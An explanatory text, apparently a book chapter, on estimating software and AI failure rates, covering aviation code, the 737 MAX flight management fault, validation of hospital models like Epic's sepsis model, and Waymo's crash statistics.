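Engineers can't directly count the faults that remain in a program, because they would correct any they knew about, but they can try to estimate the number from what testing found. Sundell, Lundqvist and Forsberg (2020), in *Safety-Critical Software*, derived an equation for this estimate that accounts for tests covering only part of the software, and compared it with results from a large body of military software. They were responding to the problem described in the previous section, that regulators require a certain amount of testing but not evidence of a failure rate.

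A much simpler calculation shows the idea and its weakness. Suppose that tests exercise 90 per cent of what a program can do and find every fault in that part, 180 in all. If faults are spread evenly, the untested tenth contains another 20. But 20 is too low. Faults are unlikely to be spread evenly, because the untested part consists largely of situations that the testers did not think of, and the programmers probably did not think of them either. Tests also miss faults in code that they do exercise, as the missing brackets show.

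Examining finished software with a different method can also reveal faults that testing missed. The UK Ministry of Defence did this for the C-130J transport aircraft, whose software developers had followed DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Its analysts used static analysis, which examines code without running it. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports that they found potentially dangerous errors even in level A code. They also found no clear difference in quality between level A and level B code, although level A requires more work, including MC/DC.

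Yet serious accidents from faulty aircraft code are very rare. In *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, accepted that certification seemed to work but argued that nobody knew quite why. Like the National Research Council, he saw the industry's careful culture as a possible reason, along with its experience and its habit of changing designs gradually. The reason matters to anyone who wants to copy the rules elsewhere, because if they work only among people who have built flight computers for 30 years, a start-up that follows every step may get a much worse result.

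Rushby also asked how careful work on a program could support a claim about failure rates. He and the statistician Bev Littlewood answered that reviews and tests give grounds for believing that a program has no dangerous fault at all. If the chance of such a fault is one in 1,000, and a program with the fault would fail once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the two gives an average of one failure in 10 million hours. That is an average of nine failures over the 90 million flight hours of the fleet in the previous section. The average is misleading because there would be no failures in 999 cases out of 1,000, and about 9,000 in the remaining case if nobody corrected the fault after the first failure.

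This reasoning could explain how a fleet can fly for decades without a software failure, even though testing could never have ruled one out. Its weak point is the figure of one in 1,000, which is a judgement about how thorough people were. The reasoning also covers only faults in the program, so it would miss a case like the MCAS software on the 737 MAX, which met its requirements.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old security flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. FFmpeg numbered the sections of each video frame, but it also used the number 65,535 to mark an empty place in a table, so it treated a section with that number as an empty place. Ordinary video frames have far fewer sections, so running the line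 again on ordinary video would not have exposed the flaw.

The account comes from the company that sells the model, and nobody had developed FFmpeg to aviation standards. Attackers also look for inputs that would hardly ever occur by chance, so many security flaws would never cause an aircraft accident. Still, the case is strong evidence against assuming that code is sound just because tests have run it many times. It also suggests that teams with certified code should try such tools on it, as the Ministry of Defence did with static analysis.

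### The 737 flight management software

In November 2024, WestJet pilots noticed an anomaly in the flight management computer of a 737 MAX during a validation flight before the aircraft entered service. The Canadian airline was the first to report the anomaly to Boeing with supporting data, according to Reuters' *Selon une note de service, WestJet a été la première à signaler* (2026).

The fault affects vertical navigation, or VNAV, which keeps the aircraft at the planned altitude at each point along its route. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* (2026) reports that VNAV can disengage when the crew breaks off a landing during a precision approach with the autopilot engaged, then changes the flight plan stored in the computer. This leaves the aircraft with a simpler form of automatic pitch control, so the crew has to do more of the work on the next approach.

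The fault is in versions 14 and 14.1 of the software. Boeing reviewed WestJet's report and decided in February 2025 that the fault was not a safety issue. Boeing did not tell other airlines about it until 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* (2026), which relied on reports in the aviation press. That year, further information from airlines led Boeing to convene a formal safety review board, which sent its findings to the FAA. CBS News reports that Boeing told airlines to expect new guidance for pilots in November 2026 and corrected software in 2028, and that it was trying to release both sooner.

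The FAA was about to certify the 737 MAX 10, the largest model of the aircraft, which had used version 14.1 during its certification tests. The FAA paused certification to look at the fault.

Boeing argued that the autopilot keeps working when VNAV disengages, and that all pilots learn to land without VNAV. An FAA review board met on 2 October 2026 and agreed that there was no safety problem. The agency's reasons were that pilots keep full control of the aircraft and that what they see in the cockpit is "clear and unambiguous" (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). The FAA did not rule out acting on new information, according to Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue* (2026).

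The airlines objected because of crew workload. A crew that has just abandoned a landing is close to the ground, often in bad weather, and already busy. "How busy do you want your crew to be?" one airline source asked CBS News. Southwest and United told Boeing that they would not accept new aircraft with the affected software. Southwest, United, American and Alaska all said that none of the aircraft they were flying used it.

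VNAV was only one reason for their refusal. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US airlines had avoided version 14 for years because of other glitches, and preferred a version from nearly a decade earlier. Their decision is therefore harder to treat as a judgment on this one fault, but it does show that customers who knew the software well trusted it less than its certification would suggest.

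The two sides disagree over whether the fault is minor or major on the FAA's severity scale. The FAA's stated reasons are good evidence against a catastrophic rating. When MCAS malfunctioned, it moved the aircraft's controls, whereas this fault removes a form of automatic guidance and leaves the autopilot running. But those reasons do not fully address the airlines' concerns. The pilots at Pittsburgh also had full control and could plainly see that their displays had gone blank, yet the NTSB found that the distraction contributed to a landing on the wrong runway. Simulator trials would be convincing if ordinary crews encountered the fault without warning, at low altitude and in bad weather. Neither Boeing nor the FAA has published results from such trials.

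They have not published a technical explanation of the fault either, so it is unknown which test missed it, or whether any test should have caught it. The requirements may have left out changes to the route after an abandoned landing. The testers may have tried such changes, but never with this type of approach and the autopilot engaged. Someone may even have seen VNAV disengage and considered it acceptable. If all the reported circumstances are necessary, the fault appears only when at least four conditions combine, and testing every pair of conditions could easily miss it.

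Flight testing was not guaranteed to find the problem. Boeing flew the MAX 10 for 976 flights and more than 2,060 hours, but few test flights are likely to include an abandoned precision approach followed by a change to the stored route. WestJet's pilots found the problem on a flight to check whether the aircraft was ready for the airline to use. Airlines and hospitals have good reason to run their own trials even after the manufacturer has finished testing, because their staff will use the system in ways its designers did not try.

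The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026), and did not require a fix first. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agency dealt with the fault through a Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin, which is advisory. Another such bulletin, the FAA's *Pitot/Static Anti-Ice System* (2026), states that its recommendations are not mandatory and that the problem it describes is not an unsafe condition that would justify an order.

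Airlines that dislike version 14 have fewer options on the newest aircraft. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 can run version 13 or 14, and Boeing has been returning some new aircraft to the older software so that it can deliver them, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* (2026). The MAX 7 and MAX 10 run only on version 14. According to a Boeing presentation (2026), the newer model of the flight management computer also needs version 14 or later, and airlines cannot swap it for the older model. United, which has ordered 167 MAX 10s, will therefore have to accept version 14 as it is, wait for the correction, or persuade Boeing to deliver the correction sooner.

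## Testing a trained model on data it has not seen

The tests in the previous section can check the code that collects the triage alarm's readings and pages the nurse, but not the model's risk score, because nobody wrote down what score each patient should get. Testers can only estimate how often the score is wrong. Before training, the team sets aside some of the labelled patient records as a held-out test set. After training, the team runs the model on those records and counts the mistakes. Results on the training records would look too good, because training fits the model to those patients.

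A single mistake on the held-out set tells the tester less than a failed test of ordinary code does. The mistake may not come from any single fault that someone could correct, and Wiesbrock points out that a customer may be content with one wrong answer in 10,000. The tester therefore reports an error rate, which is useful only if the test set contains the same kinds of cases as the system will meet, in the same proportions. The small test sets in the previous section do not meet this condition. The nine tests that covered every pair of settings used a low battery as often as mains power, so a tester could not use their failures to estimate the failure rate on the wards.

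In stricter statistical terms, the assumption is that the test cases are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often take this for granted. The assumption rarely holds exactly in a hospital, because the test records come from the past and often from elsewhere.

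### What 300 cases without a miss can show

Suppose a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, finds all 300 septic patients in a held-out set. Its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate may be higher, because the next 300 septic patients could include one that the model misses.

Call the true miss rate p. The chance that the model catches one septic patient is 1 − p, and the chance that it catches n independent patients in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The confidence bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

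(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a model misses none of the 300 septic patients in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A model that missed more than one septic patient in 100 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of that result. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that takes more patients. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 septic patients and no misses.

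If 20 of the 300 patients were taking drugs that suppress fever, and the model caught all of them too, the upper bound on its miss rate for this group would be roughly 3/20, or 15 per cent. The exact equation gives 14 per cent, so the model could still miss about one in seven such patients. A single miss among the 20 would raise the bound to 22 per cent.

The triage alarm has to catch 84 per cent of deteriorating patients in every named group. To show this with 95 per cent confidence for patients on beta blockers, the team needs to test the alarm on 18 deteriorating patients from that group with no misses, or 28 with one miss. At the invented rate of 25 such patients per 100,000 patient-days, a full 30-bed ward would take almost seven years to provide 18 and just over ten to provide 28.

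In an estimate of how many cases a model misses, only patients who have the condition count towards the sample size n, and each patient counts once. Many hospital models produce a new score every few minutes, and a hundred correct scores for one person in one afternoon amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

### Coverage measures for neural networks

The 3/n rule gives the number of test cases needed to bound a model's average failure rate, but it does not show whether the tests have reached every part of the model. Researchers have tried to measure that by adapting structural coverage. A neural network is made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. *Neuron coverage*, which is modelled on statement coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. Other researchers have adapted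 MC/DC to check that tests exercise both the features and the way simple features combine into complex ones.

Wiesbrock accepts that such measures can point to systematic errors, but argues that they cannot establish validity because they do not account for how often each input occurs. The two testers of his cat and dog program could both have activated every neuron and still reported different accuracies.

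A second difficulty is that a neuron that never became active has no readable purpose, so the tester learns little from finding it, whereas a line of code that never ran can point the team to a missing test. Wiesbrock instead models the operating conditions statistically and uses the model to calculate how many cases to test. This gives a stopping point, but only for an average, and only if somebody can supply the frequencies of those conditions.

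### How the estimate goes wrong

*Leakage* occurs when a model has information during the test that it will not have in use. One admission of a patient may be in the training data and another in the test set. Or the record may contain something that happened after the moment of prediction, such as an order for antibiotics from a doctor who already suspected sepsis. The usual sign is a test result that looks too good, followed by a sharp drop in performance on new patients. Testers can expose leakage by keeping all of a patient's admissions in the same set, taking the test cases from a later period than the training cases, and deleting everything staff entered after the moment of prediction.

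Wrong labels are harder to notice, because the model learns the mistake in training and the test counts it as correct. Even careful experts can produce different labels by applying different standards. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* gives an example from IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Specialists graded one group of Dutch patients by two standards. IDx-DR found 91 per cent of the patients who needed referral by the first standard and 68 per cent by the second. A team can look for this problem by having specialists relabel a sample of cases without seeing the first label or the model's output, and reporting how often the labels differ.

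A model that identifies bears by the snow behind them has learned a *shortcut*. If the test photographs have the same snow, the model will score very well on held-out data. The tester has to break the connection between bears and snow, for example by using photographs of bears on grass and dogs in snow. If a patient alarm treats frequent readings as a sign of danger, the tester could delete readings until every patient has one an hour and see whether the scores of sick patients fall.

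*Rare subgroups* disappear in an average, as the 20 patients on fever-suppressing drugs did. The team can avoid this by reporting each group separately, with its number of positive cases and its confidence bound. If a group is too small, the team can collect extra cases from it, then weight the groups by their true shares when calculating the overall rate. Published studies seldom do this. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found clinical studies for 13 AI devices that manufacturers later recalled. The studies reported results by sex for one of these devices and by age for two.

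*Repeated use of one test set* can also exaggerate a model's performance. Suppose that a team tries 20 versions of a model on the same 300 positive cases, that every version truly catches 84 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. By luck alone, the best version will score about 88 per cent on average, and the team will choose that version and report its score. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but it grows with every version tried. It appears as a drop in the chosen version's score on new patients. The team should compare versions on one set and keep another for a single final test. Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to run that final test.

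A held-out set does not reveal *distribution shift* if it comes from the same source as the training data. In one common form, called covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a camera system trained on daytime pictures is used at night. Hodge and colleagues list causes that include blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers anticipated, and training data that lacks cases too dangerous or expensive to collect. The right answer for a given input can also change. If a hospital starts using a new drug that slows the heart, a normal pulse may belong to a sicker patient than before. To expose shift, the team has to test at the hospital that will use the model. It can run the model there without sending alerts, record the scores, and compare them with what happened to the patients.

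### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gave each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

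Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, it flagged 18 per cent of all stays, and only about 12 per cent of those flagged involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic cases, or 67 per cent. It did identify 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, which is the help a hospital would want from it.

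In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh gives two reasons for the gap. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model could therefore score well by raising the alarm just as the doctor acted, when the doctor no longer needed it. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician intervened and used a definition of sepsis closer to the official ones.

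Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. That is a fair defence of Epic's calculations, but it doesn't help a hospital that bought the model to find patients its doctors had missed.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Distribution shift seems to explain part of this variation. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

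Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is trained on each hospital's past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the scores it produced in live operation during 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. This is good evidence that the new version is better. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

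The new model still needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of septic patients, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer septic patients with Emory's setting. At the settings that caught 60 per cent, between 13 and 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan's AUC also depended on how it was calculated. It was 0.82 with each visit counted once, but 0.75 with every score counted separately and judged by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

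Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. These were 30 per cent of all septic patients at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught 42 per cent of septic patients instead of 60 per cent.

The model can also affect the labels it is tested against. A patient counted as septic only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert from the model may prompt a doctor to order them. A large effect is unlikely, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new version was introduced.

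### Testing before sale, in the place of use

Hospitals installed Epic's first model widely before outsiders published tests of it. IDx-DR, the retinal system, went through a trial before the FDA authorised it in 2018. It is autonomous, meaning that no clinician interprets the photograph, so nobody is there to catch its mistakes. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it in primary care offices, where its maker intended it to be used. The trial was prospective, meaning that the researchers recruited patients for the test rather than selecting old records.

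The trial had 900 participants at 10 sites. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which summarises the trial, reports that IDx-DR correctly identified 87.2 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it. IDx-DR could grade the images of 96.1 per cent of patients.

A trial like this prevents several of the problems above. The test patients' photographs cannot leak into the training data if they have not been taken yet, and the team cannot try 20 versions on them. The mix of patients and equipment is also closer to that in actual use. If the researchers publish their measures and statistical tests in advance, they cannot pick the most favourable ones afterwards. Readers should still check when the plan was registered. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a maker-funded study of a later version, describes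 itself as preregistered, but it began enrolling participants on 3 March 2023 and registered its plan on 29 March.

Labels can still be disputed in a prospective trial, as the two results for the Dutch patients show. A trial also leaves open how to count patients whom the system cannot assess, though a clinic must still care for them. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity (the share of sick patients identified) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) were both lower when the count included people with no photograph or an unusable one.

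High accuracy also doesn't guarantee better health for patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and linked 34 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main measure such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied partly on links in the FDA's published summaries, so it may have missed some trials, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

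### Recalls of AI devices

If inadequate testing lets faults through, devices without clinical validation should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices that took the same regulatory route. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7).

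The association is weaker evidence than it looks. "No reported validation" means that the FDA's public summary mentions none, but the manufacturer may have done some privately. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls, but 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which no test of a model would find. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices and had 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another explanation is that their products are more widely used, so more people can notice a fault. The study also left out software corrections that manufacturers did not label as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

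Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied a similar question using 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. Before adjustment, recalls were again more common among devices without a clinical study (7.8 per cent) than among those with one (2.6 per cent). After adjustment for other features, devices whose study information was missing had 1.39 times the rate of recall, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80 per cent probability. Recall was much more clearly associated with combining software and hardware; devices that did so had 4.45 times the recall rate of software alone.

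The two studies draw on overlapping lists, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Together they make it plausible that clinical validation prevents some recalls, but they do not show how many. Ren and colleagues also found that the most common kind of problem, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how people used the device. A held-out test set cannot reveal that kind of problem because it contains only inputs and labels.

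### What the triage team could claim

Suppose the triage team avoids all these mistakes. It takes 300 patients who deteriorated on the three hospitals' wards after the training period, has clinicians check the labels, and runs the final model on them once. The model identifies 264, or 88 per cent. Allowing for chance in the selection of patients, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true figure is at least 84 per cent, which is what the safety claim requires of the model on average.

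The claim also assumed that nurses on their rounds would notice nine out of ten of the patients the alarm missed, which the 88 per cent figure does not measure. The team could check this roughly by giving experienced nurses the records of the 36 missed patients, mixed with those of healthy patients.

The result also applies only to these wards, with their present patients, staff and equipment, and it is an average across patients. If a patient arrives with a combination of illness and drugs that none of the 300 had, the model will still produce a score, but the team will have no test result for anyone like that patient.

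## Counting failure-free operation, and what simulation adds

A held-out test measures the error rate per case, on cases already collected. Safety claims for aircraft and cars are usually rates per hour or per mile, and they cover everything the system encounters. The direct way to support such a claim is to run the complete system under its operating conditions and record how long it goes without a failure.

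Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that failures are independent of each other. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To rule out the rate λ with confidence C, a team has to run the system for so long that a system with this rate would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

e^(−λt) = 1 − C

t = −ln(1 − C)/λ

At 95 per cent confidence the time needed is about 3/λ, which is the 3/n bound with hours in place of patients.

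The testing time is practical when the required failure rate is modest. If a hospital alarm may freeze no more than once in 50,000 hours, the team needs 150,000 failure-free hours, which 100 alarms running together would accumulate in about nine weeks. For the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the formula requires 3 billion failure-free hours. That is over 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 33 times the lifetime flying of the fleet of 1,000 aircraft imagined earlier.

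Cars fall in between. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred on the way, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

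These figures apply only if conditions during the run match those of use, somebody notices every failure, and nobody changes the system. Strictly, a software update resets the count to zero, because it may introduce a new fault.

### Why a long clean record falls short

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked whether any method could avoid such long tests. One candidate was to record the times between failures as programmers fix one fault after another, and to extrapolate the improvement. But the last faults left in a good program cause failures most rarely, so the wait for the next failure soon becomes as long as the test this method was meant to avoid.

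Another candidate was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred is common to both, they will fail together once in 10 million hours. Telling these cases apart takes a test long enough to observe the joint failures, which is the test the team wanted to avoid. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

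Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t clean hours, high rates have become unlikely, and averaging over the rates that remain gives

chance of s more clean hours = t/(t + s)

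If s equals t, the chance is one half. A system that has run for ten years without failing has only even odds of running another ten, and a one-in-eleven chance of running another hundred. The exact odds depend on how the observer expresses ignorance (one common alternative gives 71 per cent instead of 50), but no reasonable choice justifies confidence in a billion failure-free hours after observing a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including good development practice and separately written versions, and concluded that none of it could make up so large a difference.

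### What earlier evidence can add

Few observers are that ignorant about a program that people have already reviewed and tested. Rushby and Littlewood use the review and testing to derive a probability that the program has no dangerous fault, and Bayes' theorem can combine that probability with the evidence from a run without failures.

Take the code that pages nurses in the triage alarm. Suppose that the reviewers have good grounds for a 90 per cent probability that it has no dangerous fault, and that a fault, if there is one, would cause a failure once in 1,000 hours on average. The code then runs for 3,000 hours without failing. A faulty program would have had about a 5 per cent chance of doing that, so the probability of a fault is now

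(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.006

The probability of a fault has fallen from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in 100,000 hours, a faulty program would have had a 97 per cent chance of running without failure, and the probability falls only from 10 to 9.7 per cent.

The team does not know how often a fault, if the system has one, would cause failures. It can calculate the chance of a future failure for every possible rate and use the highest, an approach that Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) developed in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*. The next 3,000 hours are fairly safe whatever the rate, because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have caused one already, and one that causes very rare failures probably won't cause any in that time.

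| Probability of no dangerous fault, before the run | Worst-case chance of failure in the next 3,000 hours | Worst-case chance of failure in the next 300,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 48% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

With the 90 per cent prior, the probability of a second clean run rises from 50 per cent to at least 97 per cent. But over a future a hundred times longer than the test (the last column), the worst-case risk is almost the same as the 10 per cent the reviewers started with, so nearly all the confidence comes from their judgement.

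The 90 per cent therefore needs evidence, ideally a record of similar programs that passed the same reviews. If 10 in 100 later turned out to have dangerous faults, 90 per cent is about right. To support 99.9 per cent in this way, the company would need about 3,000 similar programs with no dangerous fault in any of them. Few companies have written that many, so they usually base high priors on the quality of the development process. But Ladkin found no reliable link between the quality of the process and the quality of the product. The reviewers may also all have misread the same requirement.

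Nobody can claim a 90 per cent probability that a trained model will never make a mistake. A developer could use the previous version's good record as prior evidence for the new one, but this works only if the changes between them were harmless.

### Building and weighting scenarios

Before deploying driverless cars, a company can test them on the road with a human at the wheel, or on a closed track or in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. It cannot first run them without a driver for 275 million miles, because that would already be deploying them.

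Engineers usually organise these tests by scenario. In a "cut-in", for example, a car in the next lane moves in front of the test car and brakes. Engineers describe the scenario with a few numbers, such as the two speeds, the gap and the braking force, and then vary them. They take scenarios from recorded driving, crash reports and the hazard analysis. Some simulators generate artificial camera and radar signals. Others give the driving software the position of every object directly, which is faster but leaves out any failure to detect those objects.

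In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A few thousand miles are enough to reject a system that crashes this often, but accepting a good one takes many more miles because its crashes are so rare.

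Simulation can shorten the wait if engineers make dangerous situations more frequent than they are on the road and then correct for the higher frequency. Suppose 1 per cent of real cut-ins leave a very short gap. A team runs 10,000 simulated cut-ins and gives half of them a very short gap. The car crashes in 400 of the 5,000 short-gap runs and in none of the others.

The raw crash rate of 4 per cent is far higher than the rate on the road because short gaps are 50 times as common in the test. Each short-gap run therefore counts as only 1/50 of a run, so the 400 crashes become 8 in 10,000, or 0.08 per cent. Wiesbrock applies the same correction to the testers of his cat and dog program. Without the extra short gaps, the team would have expected only about 8 crashes in its 10,000 runs, and its estimate would have been much less precise.

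The correction depends on the figure of 1 per cent, which has to come from real-road data. If short gaps are 3 per cent of cut-ins, the crash rate is 0.24 per cent. The team also learns most about the danger it expected. Each run with a longer gap counts nearly double in the estimate, and 5,000 runs without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.06 per cent. Crashes with longer gaps could therefore nearly double the total.

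Choosing which situations to make more frequent is hard when many cars interact, because only a few moments in a long drive matter. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at those moments. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

### Checking the simulator against the road

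A simulated crash rate is only as accurate as the simulator. If simulated tyres grip a wet road too well, the simulated car will stop in time when a real one would not. Engineers can check the simulator by replaying recorded drives and comparing the simulated braking and distances with the real ones, or by running the same scenario on a track and in simulation. These checks work best for ordinary driving, which fills most of the records. Crashes and near misses are rare in the records, so the simulator is hardest to check in the situations that determine the crash rate.

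Other people's behaviour is harder to model than tyres. In January 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. Waymo also used its model of a fully attentive human driver to estimate that such a driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour in the same situation.

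That may well be right about the braking. But if the "same situation" includes a speed of 17 miles an hour, the comparison leaves out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing children, a crossing guard and a parked car that blocked the view. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that covers how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

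A simulator can combine only the things its builders put into it, although the combinations can be surprising. Liu and colleagues, for example, found dangerous scenarios for Autoware that they had not known about. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. Simulating more miles would not reveal such a problem unless someone had thought to include blackouts, so a company also needs some other source of ideas, such as hazard analysis, outside critics or reports from the road.

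### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo has the largest published record of driving without a human at the wheel. It counts 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last two columns of the table below follow from its published percentages and differences.

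| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |

The human figures come from police crash records and traffic counts in the same counties, and cover passenger vehicles on roads other than motorways. Waymo weights them by where in each city its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, for both its own cars and human drivers. The average human crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by human miles would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as bad in comparison as it should.

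Some choices are more open to argument. Waymo has to report every injury crash, but about 32 per cent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the company raises the human injury benchmark to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers, for whom nobody has reliable mileage figures.

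None of this is likely to fully explain a difference this large. If the human benchmarks are exact, then allowing for chance, the reduction is between 79 and 85 per cent for injury crashes and between 85 and 99 per cent for serious crashes. The second range is wider because it is based on three crashes.

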